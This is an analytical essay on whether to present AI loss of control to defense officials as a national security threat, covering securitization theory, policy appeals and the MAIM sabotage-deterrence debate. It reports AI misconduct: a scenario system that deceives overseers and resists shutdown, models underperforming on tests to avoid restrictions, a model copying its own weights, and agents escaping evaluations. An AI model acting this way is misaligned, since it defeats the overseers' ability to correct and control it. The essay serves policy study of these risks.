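# Framing AI Loss of Control as a National Security Threat to Win Defense Allies

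## Loss of control and how an issue becomes a security matter

AI loss of control means that AI systems act outside human control and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. Some people who fear it present it as a threat to national security, hoping that military and intelligence officials will take up the cause. This framing treats loss of control as a danger to a particular state, which that state's security institutions should deal with. A recent example is *Sovereign Agents: The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control*, a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank on defense policy. Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) brought the warning to a general audience, reporting that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) might never stop running and so threaten national security.

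Some critics of the strategy share its supporters' fear of losing control of AI. Part of their dispute depends on a few terms that AI researchers and security officials use differently.

### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A general-purpose model can handle many kinds of task, such as writing a computer program and answering an expert's question in chemistry.

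Misuse is harm done by people who use AI as a tool, as when a novice gets a chatbot's help in making a biological weapon. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after testing could not rule out such help, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts.

Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals an AI system pursues and those its developers or users intended. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always in the same place. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach a location, and training could not reveal the error because the coin had always been there.

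A misaligned system is a nuisance as long as people can switch it off. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) presents a scenario for government planners in which they cannot, the most discussed form of loss of control. An AI company lets its newest system do much of the company's own AI research. Tests show that the system is close to being able to deceive its overseers reliably, and that it can find holes in the software that contains it. The company uses it anyway, fearing that a less careful competitor would otherwise pull ahead. The system wins employees' trust with useful scientific ideas, and it becomes able to copy itself, resist shutdown and persuade people to help it.

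Definitions differ in borderline cases, and some of the differences matter for policy. Bengio and colleagues reserve "loss of control" for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a similar threshold, "no clear path to regaining control", but includes both cases where AI systems actively undermine control and cases where people passively hand it over. A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal has a much broader definition that includes any system pursuing goals its designers did not intend, which, read literally, covers the agent with the coin.

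Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, found no agreed definition of loss of control. They instead proposed degrees of loss of control, after placing 12 scenarios from the literature on two scales: how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt.

- "Deviation" causes some harm but stays below the level of economic damage that US agencies use to mark an event of national importance.
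- "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- "Strict" loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction.

The lower boundary is a good choice for anyone who wants to talk to security officials, because it relies on a standard they already use. It also suggests that "national security threat" best describes the middle degree, since deviation is too minor for the phrase and extinction would threaten every nation.

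Stix and colleagues also found that the defense sector already uses "loss of control" to mean an adversary seizing a nuclear or autonomous weapon, the theft of information, a mishap in air combat, or interference with command systems. An official who seems to understand the phrase may have one of these meanings in mind instead.

Experts disagree about how likely AI loss of control is. Bengio and colleagues report that some find even human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at the level loss of control would require. That summer, AI agents broke out of evaluations and reached real systems, as Verma recounts in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as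 Controlling Them* (2026).

### Three claims under one name

"AI is a national security threat" can mean that a rival state may get powerful AI first, that hostile people may misuse it, or that the system may escape control. A listener can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two, and each calls for a different remedy.

If the danger is a rival, the obvious answer is to build faster and stop the rival from copying the results. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, give two American examples. They counted 696 references to China in a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress. In 2024, another advisory body to Congress, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to speed up development of artificial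 general intelligence.

Preventing misuse means keeping dangerous abilities from people who would use them to do harm. A government might require developers to limit what their models can do in biology, or tighten the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

The remedy for escape is restraint and inspection at home. Wasil and colleagues want the government to interview employees of AI companies regularly, place resident inspectors inside the companies as the nuclear industry does, write emergency plans with agreed triggers, and settle "red lines" with other countries. Stix and colleagues would give each AI system only the permissions its task requires and take special care in high-stakes settings, including the military. Part of this remedy would therefore apply to the officials the message is meant to win over, which is not true of the other two remedies.

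The same measure sometimes addresses several threats. Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever copies them has the model. Guarding them against Chinese theft also keeps them from terrorists, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells add that it may make runaway progress less likely. Wasil and colleagues also want weights protected, because a government can do little about a dangerous system once copies have leaked. But a response to one threat can make another worse. In the scenario about the AI company, fear of a competitor pushes the company to use a system it does not trust. A government that hears "national security threat" and concludes that it must win a race has mistaken a warning about loss of control for one about a rival, and may make an AI's escape more likely.

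### Securitization theory

The outcome thus depends on what an audience concludes from the warning. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, addresses this with a theory of securitization from international relations. Securitization means persuading an audience that an issue threatens survival and so justifies measures outside normal politics.

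The theory has four main parts, which Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains with references to the book. A speaker, usually someone with authority, declares that something's existence is under threat. It must have an accepted claim to survive, and is often the state, though it can be an industry, a religious community or an animal species. An audience, which may be the public or a small circle of political and military leaders, must then accept the declaration. If it does, exceptional measures such as emergency powers or the use of force become legitimate. Until then, the speaker has only made a "securitizing move".

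E-IR's *Securitisation Theory*, a chapter from a beginner's textbook, treats France's response to the Paris attacks of November 13, 2015, as a successful securitization. After the attacks, President François Hollande declared that France was at war with the Islamic State group. The chapter identifies Hollande as the speaker and France and its way of life as what was under threat. He ordered a state of emergency and increased air strikes in Syria.

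The theory builds on the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea that some utterances are acts. Saying "I do" at a wedding, for example, changes who is married. Wæver's 1995 essay *Securitization and Desecuritization* applied this idea to the word "security," arguing that an official who uses it claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary. Wæver was wary of the results. Because the word is historically tied to defense and the state, applying it to an issue gives the state the leading role in handling it, which he wrote is "not always an improvement."

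Securitization theory explains how an issue comes to be treated as a threat, not whether the threat is real. Scholars who apply it to Hollande's speech ask how the Islamic State group's attacks came to count as a war, without doubting that the group carried them out. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells likewise argue that a successful securitization of AI shows only that somebody's portrayal of the danger was persuasive. Real dangers can also fail to alarm people, as with traffic accidents, which societies accept as a fact of life even though they kill far more people each year than terrorism, according to Critical Legal Thinking. So the theory cannot settle whether AI systems will escape control, and calling the warning a "securitizing move" does not refute it.

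Not all scholars share Wæver's preference for returning issues to normal politics. Some argue that the climate crisis is dire enough to justify securitizing it, because nothing else would mobilize the resources. Advocates of the national security message make much the same assumption about AI.

In terms of the theory, advocates on AI loss of control are in a weak position because they are mostly researchers and think tanks. E-IR classes academics and think tanks as "functional actors", who influence a debate but lack the power to lift an issue out of normal politics. Politicians have that power, and the military and intelligence services do much to define what counts as a threat. The advocates therefore need to convince officials, and then need those officials to make the case to everyone else.

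The thing under threat, in the national security version, is the state; many scientists name humanity instead, which scholars call macrosecuritization.

The audience is the defense establishment and, above it, the president and the legislature. This audience may listen politely and do nothing. In Wasil and colleagues' scenario, officials have heard of runaway AI and do not dismiss it, but they rank it below China and AI-enabled weapons. Securitization theory offers little help in predicting such a response. *The Audience in Securitization Theory* argues that scholars still need a better way to identify which audiences a speaker must persuade, which is a serious gap for anyone who wants to use the theory to guide lobbying.

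Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells distinguish exceptional measures from normal politics. Requiring developers to report how they train and test large models belongs to normal politics, since drug makers and the aviation industry already follow similar rules. A regime in which the government registers, monitors and controls every AI system above a certain level of ability would probably require securitization first. By that standard, much of what Wasil and colleagues propose, such as employee interviews and emergency drills, could pass without a declaration of emergency.

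Advocates who succeed will not choose the measures that follow. Wæver argues that state elites ultimately decide what counts as a security problem, and that they can use the label to gain control over an issue. An AI researcher who persuades a general that loss of control is a matter of national survival also gives the general a reason to take charge of the issue.

### Safety and security

English distinguishes safety, which is about preventing accidents, from security, which is about stopping adversaries. Many languages use one word for both, as Chinese does with *ānquán*, including in discussions of AI. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) illustrates the difference by likening worrying only about misuse of AI to worrying about who is flying a plane and ignoring the plane's condition.

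Safety and security call for different ways of thinking. A safety engineer looks for faults, such as a cracked wing, which can't deliberately evade inspection. A security officer expects an opponent who will adapt to every defense, but whom the officer can hope to deter, arrest or keep out.

An AI system that resists correction starts as an accident, but under inspection it can behave more like an opponent. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly recognize when they are being tested. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities when researchers told them that high scores would bring restrictions. In one laboratory study, a model that had the opportunity copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights to new servers. These laboratory results don't show what, if anything, the models experience, but they do undermine the engineer's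 basic tool, a test whose subject does not react to being tested. Security officers are hardly better placed, because the adversary is their company's own product, already inside the building, and they can't deter it by threatening a capital city or stop it by arresting an accomplice.

Other forms of loss of control fit the security model even less. When people gradually hand decisions to AI systems until they can no longer take them back, there is no adversary. Stix and colleagues add that a plain malfunction, without misalignment, could also cause loss of control. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* mentions people who deliberately release highly autonomous systems, and the security model fits that case well because there is intent behind it.

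The distinction affects what institutions work on. In the week that Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, the Center for AI Policy objected to a mission built around harms with a clear perpetrator, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. There is no perpetrator when a system fails by itself in an electricity grid.

### The defense establishment and its would-be allies

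The defense establishment consists of the military, the intelligence agencies, the nuclear weapons laboratories, and the officials, legislators and contractors around them. Neither it nor the wider government holds a single view. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded 25 American texts on AI by theme. In the National Security Commission's report, militarization accounted for 10.67% of the coded passages and regulation for 3.34%. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the shares were 1.60% and 20.32%. The researchers attribute the contrast mainly to the two bodies' mandates but concede that the change of president may also have contributed. The sample is too small to separate the two explanations. Still, advocates have reason to consider which office receives their message, since a body whose job is to face adversaries is likely to look for an adversary.

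People who take loss of control seriously hold four positions on whether to present it as a national security threat. Supporters of national security framing want the defense establishment as an ally because it has money, authority and political attention that AI researchers lack. Supporters of deterrence want rival states to hold each other back by threatening to sabotage any bid for AI dominance, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Those who speak for humanity as a whole want governments to treat loss of control as a common danger, since a system that escaped one country's control would not stay within that country's borders. Defenders of civilian control want legislatures, regulators and courts to manage the risk through ordinary rules, as they do for medicines and aircraft.

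## The case for winning defense officials over

Supporters of national security framing rely on a chain of four steps. Their warning has to reach officials, who have to accept loss of control as a threat in its own right. They then have to commit money and legal authority, and agencies have to use these to keep AI systems under human control. Supporters take this roundabout route to safer AI because defense bodies can do things that researchers, companies and civilian regulators mostly cannot.

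### What defense bodies can offer

Civilian regulators usually learn from accidents. After a plane crashes, investigators find the cause and the rules change. An AI system that escaped human control for good would leave no second chance, so someone has to prepare for it in advance, as military planners routinely do for events that have never happened.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise by RAND, a research organization with long ties to the Pentagon, in which players act as the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control, which are spreading through computer systems worldwide. The players said the United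 States had no plan for finding the compromised machines and shutting them down.

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), from the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, applies an intelligence technique called indications and warning to AI systems. Intelligence analysts use it to list the signs that would come before an attack, such as troops leaving their barracks, and then watch for them.

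Spy agencies can also find out what foreign laboratories are building. This matters because a careless laboratory abroad could lose control of a system that then spreads everywhere, and because an agreement to slow down does little good if nobody can check who is keeping to it. Wasil and colleagues add that intercepted messages might reveal a plan to steal a dangerous model before the theft happens. But the agencies help least at home, which is a large gap because American companies build many of the most capable systems. Harris and Harris (2025) point out in *America's Superintelligence Project* that American agencies do not spy on American companies but Chinese agencies do, so Beijing may at times know more about OpenAI's newest work than Washington does.

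Some tests of AI models require classified knowledge. To find out whether a chatbot reveals how to build a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know which answers are right, and many of the people who know work at the nuclear weapons laboratories and hold security clearances. A civilian agency can bring them in temporarily but would struggle to replace them. These tests address misuse, though, and a model that passes could still escape control. They help with loss of control only indirectly, because an escaped system that knows less about weapons could do less damage.

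Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that a company acting alone probably can't protect model weights from a determined state. He thinks protecting them would take extreme vetting and constant monitoring of staff, work in rooms built for handling secrets, and physical protection of data centers. Wasil and colleagues suggest isolated networks and hardware that cannot communicate with the outside. Such barriers would hinder an AI system trying to escape as well as a spy trying to break in, so they are the most direct contribution a defense agency could offer. But they only work while the model stays inside them, and a company that sells access to its model has to connect it to outside systems.

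A government can also order a company to stop work on a dangerous AI system. In Wasil and colleagues' scenario, officials use the first 48 hours to do this, secure the system's weights and call in experts. RAND's players were less sure that such orders would work. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable, and they would have needed the cooperation of the companies that made and ran them.

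The last advantage is political, since many politicians who oppose regulation make an exception for defense. Vice President JD Vance warned in February 2025 that too much regulation would paralyze a promising technology. CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), which took its title from that speech, argues that an administration can leave innovation to companies but must still protect national security. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, made a bolder request. Its *Recommendations for AI Action Plan* asked the Trump administration to require off-switches in all advanced AI systems to safeguard national security. Such a mandate is regulation, and the institute used security language to get it a hearing.

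### The main appeals

Only one of the main appeals to security officials, by Wasil and colleagues in July 2024, leads with loss of control. The other two emergencies it covers are a foreign state's theft of model weights and an openly released model that helps people make biological weapons. Wasil and colleagues list assumptions they consider plausible, such as that AI could greatly speed up AI research and that developers may be unable to control what goals a system acquires. They argue that a government should prepare even if only some of these are true. Security planners already reason this way about terrorism and pandemics.

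Their immediate requests are modest, but they think that in a real emergency the United States would probably nationalize AI development and seek an agreement with China. If no agreement were possible, they concede, a race between the two countries might leave scientists too little time to make the technology safe. The paper also relied on reporting rules in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Research on loss of control has continued since then. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), is devoted entirely to the subject.

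The State Department paid for another early appeal. In November 2022 it turned to Gladstone AI, a four-person firm that briefs officials on AI, according to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*. Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) delivered the resulting report, *Defense in Depth*, in February 2024 after speaking with more than 200 people. They name two dangers, weaponization and loss of control, and usually put weaponization, a form of misuse, first. They argue that the spread of advanced AI makes both worse, because a thief could turn a stolen American model against the United States and each additional developer could lose control of its systems.

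They measure progress by "breakout time", the time someone would need to train a system from scratch that matches the best existing ones. Their example rules aim to keep this at 18 months for a model equal to GPT-4, which was a leading model at the time. The government would begin with export controls and temporary safeguards, and Congress would later create an agency to license frontier AI, with emergency powers for fast-moving incidents. This plan is strikingly civilian for a report meant to alarm security officials, since its main remedy is a regulator.

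The same firm's next report, published in April 2025, has a very different emphasis. Harris and Harris, two of the 2024 plan's three authors, lead with China. They write that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI laboratory, and they describe how a government-backed project to build superintelligence might work. Loss of control is now one of four challenges, alongside supply chains, security at AI companies and oversight. They still take it seriously, and say that superintelligence may prove impossible to control. But they want the project to balance work on control against "an imperative for speed", a phrase that would have fit poorly in the 2024 plan.

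Mark Beall, the third author, went into political advocacy. VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety* found it strange that Beall's new political fundraising group, Americans for AI Safety, launched on the day the first report came out. In June 2025, Beall told a House committee on competition with China that the United States faced two races, one for economic and military dominance and one against time to control superintelligence, according to the newsletter Nimitz Tech. This is probably the neatest way anyone has found to raise loss of control with an audience that came to hear about China. Clark (2025), in *Testimony of Jack Clark*, made a similar argument at the same hearing on behalf of the AI company Anthropic, saying that the country had to win the race and also get safety right.

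In his June 2024 essay, Aschenbrenner argues first from rivalry with China. He predicts that the US government will take charge of building superintelligence by 2027 or 2028, perhaps by working with AI companies as it does with aircraft makers. He also argues that this would be safer, because competing startups might rush through the most dangerous period, while a single project with a secure lead could use some of that lead to solve safety problems. American caution would make little difference if China had already stolen the model weights. He admits he has no confidence that a government project would be competent, but he is confident that the alternative is worse.

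Critics have challenged both the politics and the logic of Aschenbrenner's essay. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a July 2024 essay, argues that his prediction helps create the dangerous world it describes. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach notes that Aschenbrenner's essay professes faith in private enterprise but calls for what Dubach considers an enormous nationalization. Aschenbrenner has since founded an AI investment fund that manages more than $1.5 billion, according to a course page at Aalborg University.

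RAND's appeal to the Senate also begins with military advantage. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) spoke to an Armed Services subcommittee in March 2025 about AI that matches or exceeds human ability across a wide range of mental tasks. The first problem is a sudden "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so complete that the victim cannot strike back. The others are a shift in the global balance of power, amateurs who can make dangerous weapons, AI systems that act as independent players (with loss of control as the extreme case), and instability as countries race. In a recorded version, Mitre asked the government to look for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon" and to write plans for emergencies, including loss of control.

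RAND's later work, including Smith and colleagues' exercise, has developed the second request more than the first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) calls for the United States to put avoiding disaster first, and describes its strategy as a plan neither to win the race nor to slow it. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) keeps the language of competition but makes risk management a core part of competing well.

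The most detailed legal proposal, *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025), starts from misuse and adapts American rules for aviation, nuclear power and dangerous biological research. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument with evidence that the model poses no unacceptable danger. Anything that later weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident. For example, if the developer had claimed that its model could not help an amateur find and exploit software flaws, and a user then got it to do so, the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could coordinate containment, investigate the model and make all relevant developers fix the weakness.

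Ortega, who works at the safety research group Apollo Research, discusses biological weapons and cyberattacks first, then loss of control as the more speculative danger. The proposal covers only models already released to the public, so it misses the stage at which loss of control is most likely to begin. In Wasil and colleagues' scenario, the system escapes while its developer is still using it privately. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write such cases for internal use as well. Apollo later addressed loss of control directly in a report by Stix and colleagues, which Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* lists.

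### Where the chain could break

Reaching officials has been the easy part, because the advocates have had the access and credibility it requires. They have held a State Department contract, received invitations from Congress, and met with serving officials. Of the 50 players in RAND's four exercises, 17 were current or former government officials.

Even an official who fully understands loss of control can do little unless a company tells the government that something is going wrong. Wasil and colleagues found in 2024 that a developer who noticed a dangerous ability outside a formal safety test had no duty to report it. A former researcher told Harris and Harris that laboratories were trying to stop technical staff from talking to the government.

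Getting officials to accept the threat is harder, because they have to see loss of control as separate from the threats they already know. Wasil and colleagues imagine a staffer who reports that a model has become very good at AI research. A senior official without the right background may not see the danger and may dismiss the report. Officials may also have other priorities. At the Senate hearing where Mitre testified, the chairman, Senator Mike Rounds, said that the Pentagon "must rapidly harness the advances of AI technologies" (The Washington Times, 2025). Rounds had just come from a closed meeting with military cyber and technology officials, so his remark is better evidence of what the committee already wanted than of how it responded to Mitre's warning.

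RAND's exercise is more encouraging. The players first asked who had attacked and whether China was involved. They wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan if it was China, but thought the United States would need China's rapid help to lock down networks if it was a rogue AI. They saw that they could not do both, which is the distinction advocates want officials to grasp. But the organizers eventually told them who had attacked, and two-thirds of the players were analysts rather than officials. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) also summarizes survey evidence that many security professionals take the risk seriously.

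The third step requires officials to spend political capital on a disaster that has not happened. Harris, Harris and Beall expected executive action to take one to three years and their new agency to take four or more, which is a long time in AI. Officials may agree and still wait for a shock. Aschenbrenner expects them to, and compares the likely response to Covid, when the government did very little and then, within weeks, committed trillions of dollars. The atomic bomb program also started slowly. After Einstein warned President Roosevelt by letter in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi received only $6,000 for research, and the full program did not begin until December 1941. Money that arrives in a panic is hard to spend well, which is a good reason to brief officials early, even if they do nothing at first.

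The last step in the chain is the weakest. Agencies that receive money for "AI security" will have many uses for it, and most of the appeals include some of those uses. Mitre asked for wonder weapons and loss-of-control plans in the same recording. In a later talk, Mitre warned that progress on one of the five problems might undermine others, according to SMA's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). Even a correct account of the danger can lead to an unexpected conclusion. America First Policy Institute's *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* (2026) acknowledges that autonomy makes AI agents hard to control, but treats this mainly as an obstacle to using more of them.

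Advocates can reduce this risk by asking for measures that, like protecting model weights, help against whichever threat an official believes in. RAND's players identified several, including stronger defenses for critical infrastructure and plans to isolate compromised data centers. Such a list leaves out the power to halt an American company's system while a rival keeps going. An official who mainly fears China has good reason to refuse that power, but in Wasil and colleagues' scenario, halting the system is the first thing the government needs to do.

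If officials never hear the warning, or hear it and do nothing, advocates have mostly wasted their time, but if officials respond by speeding up an AI race, advocates have made things worse. Let *p* be the chance that officials who act do so to prevent loss of control, *B* the good this would do, and *H* the harm if they race instead. Leaving aside the cost of lobbying, the strategy is worth trying only if *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*. If the harm would be as large as the good, *p* has to be above one half. Persuading more officials to act does not help meet this condition if *p* stays the same, because it increases the expected good and the expected harm in the same proportion.

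Aschenbrenner's best reply is that the security agencies will take over AI regardless of what anyone tells them. In that case advocates are not responsible for *H*, and any improvement in officials' understanding is a gain. *Against Aschenbrenner* denies the premise, since confident predictions of a government takeover might help cause one. If the critics are right, advocates need good odds at the last step before they begin, whereas on Aschenbrenner's view they only need to make those odds better than they would otherwise have been.

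## The case for deterrence between rivals who both fear losing control

Supporters of deterrence think advocates may be able to win over officials who mainly fear China without persuading them that loss of control is a separate threat. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that every major power has reason to stop a rival from racing to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. They say the threat of sabotage can hold both sides back. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI. Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google who chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and Alexandr Wang led Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, at the time.

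### A threat either way

The argument for deterrence starts from two ways a rival's AI project could turn out. If the rival loses control of a very powerful system, the system may threaten everyone. If the rival keeps control, it may use the system to dominate everyone else.

This argument could interest a defense ministry because it can hold however likely the rival is to lose control. Let *q* be the chance that the rival loses control, *E* the harm an escaped system would do to the watching state, and *D* the harm that state would suffer if the rival kept control. The expected harm from letting the project finish is *q* × *E* + (1 − *q*) × *D*. If domination is about as bad as an escape, this total barely changes with *q*, so a general who thinks loss of control is impossible and one who thinks it is certain should both want the project stopped. The argument only needs both outcomes to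 be intolerable, even though many people would rank extinction as far worse than domination.

Both dangers arise in what Hendrycks and colleagues call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own. If a company built one system that did world-class research at 100 times human speed, it could then run 10,000 copies. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. The state that controlled the result might overpower its rivals, but Hendrycks and colleagues think a full-speed recursion would probably escape control. Existing safeguards are only partly reliable, and nobody can repeatedly test the later stages without risking disaster.

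They do not trust a government in an AI race to stop itself. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere. They warn that officials afraid of losing an AI race might accept a risk of more than one in ten. Foreign sabotage would slow a government whose own caution had failed.

### From spying to restraint

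Under MAIM, each government watches the other's AI developers for a project that could upset the balance of power. If it finds one, it can climb a ladder of responses:

1. Spying on the developer's messages, staff devices and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as stealing model weights, spoiling training runs or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks that delete code or disable data centers and their power plants.
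4. Physical attacks on the same sites.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The lower rungs give the other side time to back down. They are also easy to disguise, because training runs often produce disappointing results even without enemy interference.

Ideally, neither government would have to escalate very far. A government has less reason to start a project it expects to lose halfway through, and if both governments reason like this, neither makes an all-out attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues think this kind of deterrence requires no treaty, only a shared understanding of the situation, and that something like it already exists. They also think a voluntary pause would fail without a threat of force, because armed forces want the dangerous abilities, such as hacking, that would trigger the pause, and each side would suspect the other of continuing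 in secret.

To keep the standoff stable, governments would also need to tell each other what they might attack, put data centers far from cities, and admit inspectors so that a rival could tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. They would leave their data centers exposed, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their defenses against missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues want the standoff to end eventually. They imagine that once relations improve, several states would supervise a slow recursion together and share the benefits.

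The strategy has two other parts. Nonproliferation keeps AI chips, model weights and dangerous abilities away from terrorists, who are harder to deter than states. Competitiveness means making chips at home instead of relying on Taiwan, securing a supply of drones, and adapting the law to AI agents. These parts also cover much of the loss-of-control problem. Hendrycks and colleagues use nonproliferation to address the deliberate release of a dangerous agent and competitiveness to address the gradual surrender of decisions to machines, leaving only the runaway recursion to deterrence.

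The plan from Hendrycks and colleagues conflicts with a common request to security officials. Aschenbrenner, like Wasil and colleagues, wants model weights protected from foreign states. Hendrycks and colleagues would protect them only from terrorists. They argue that keeping out a superpower's best spies could take years and would drive away the many Chinese researchers at American companies. It would also raise the risk of sabotage, they say, because Beijing could no longer see what it had to fear. An advocate who goes to the Pentagon has to choose which level of security to request.

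### Sabotage before the fact

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack, but under MAIM the sabotage would come before the dangerous system exists. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND, Mazarr objects that this inverts the logic of nuclear deterrence, in which peace depended on neither side being able to strike first and get away with it.

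Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons, and say that it does not depend on retaliation. This answers part of Wildeford and Delaney's critique in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, which found MAIM weaker than nuclear deterrence on several points, including whether a victim could identify its attacker and strike back.

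The reply is fair, but the new precedents are less encouraging. Unlike the United States and China, Iran has no nuclear weapons with which to answer an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves recall that Washington seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. It held back, even though China did not yet have a bomb. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She concluded that such comparisons can be useful even where the technologies differ, because they show which policies will not carry over. Here, the long nuclear peace is poor evidence that states would carry out threats of sabotage or give in to them.

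### Knowing when to act

Early warning systems can detect a nuclear launch, but progress toward superintelligence is harder to see. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold warns that American spies might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a race to superintelligence, or might miss a new model design that matters more than chips. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had cost far less to develop than its American competitors. Closer surveillance would help, but spies who can track a rival's progress can also steal its methods.

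The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI, published a second critique, *Refining MAIM* (2025). It sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence and identifies thresholds as MAIM's main weakness, because a country can approach automated research in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. Inspections would make these steps easier to see, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept them. MIRI points out that this is circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish a violation it cannot detect.

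Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a huge fleet of AI systems designing their successors without human help is a clear enough line, and that vague lines can deter too. For example, American generals have never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid.

That example is an imperfect comparison, because everyone would notice if the grid went down, whereas a company's own managers might struggle to say when AI had stopped helping their researchers and started replacing them. The line has also become harder to draw since 2025. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write that coding agents already play a crucial part in AI engineering and that the early stages of a self-reinforcing cycle have arguably begun.

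A state that recognizes the danger may still act too late. MIRI considers it plausible that a recursion would move too quickly for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to take months to years, and would use inspections to enforce earlier limits if it proved faster. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate, Delaney adds that slow progress is also a problem, because if China can stay close behind, the United States never gains a decisive lead and China has no need to attack. MAIM therefore depends on a recursion being fast enough to frighten a rival but slow enough for the rival to interrupt.

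### Stopping a project without starting a war

An attack would also have to do lasting damage. Wildeford and Delaney think developers could rebuild destroyed data centers, spread their work over many sites or hide it underground. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that an underground data center would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, could push a project's cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and would still be vulnerable to sabotage during construction.

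The record of sabotage is modest. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotage each other's projects, but both projects continue at a slower pace. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other without using nuclear weapons.

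Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, raised a more basic problem in 2025, which would remain even if sabotage worked. A state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat would still influence how the state tries. It would have to spend heavily on protection, and it might avoid a recursion if rivals had singled that out for attack. This is a much weaker claim than the original one, that no power would dare to try. Deterring a recursion would still help prevent loss of control, since that is where Hendrycks and colleagues most expect control to fail.

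The most serious objection is that sabotage could start a war. Wildeford and Delaney point to a 2018 statement of American nuclear policy, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Under that policy, even the third rung of the ladder could be extremely dangerous for China. Mazarr and the two RAND colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side studying the other's progress for a reason to strike.

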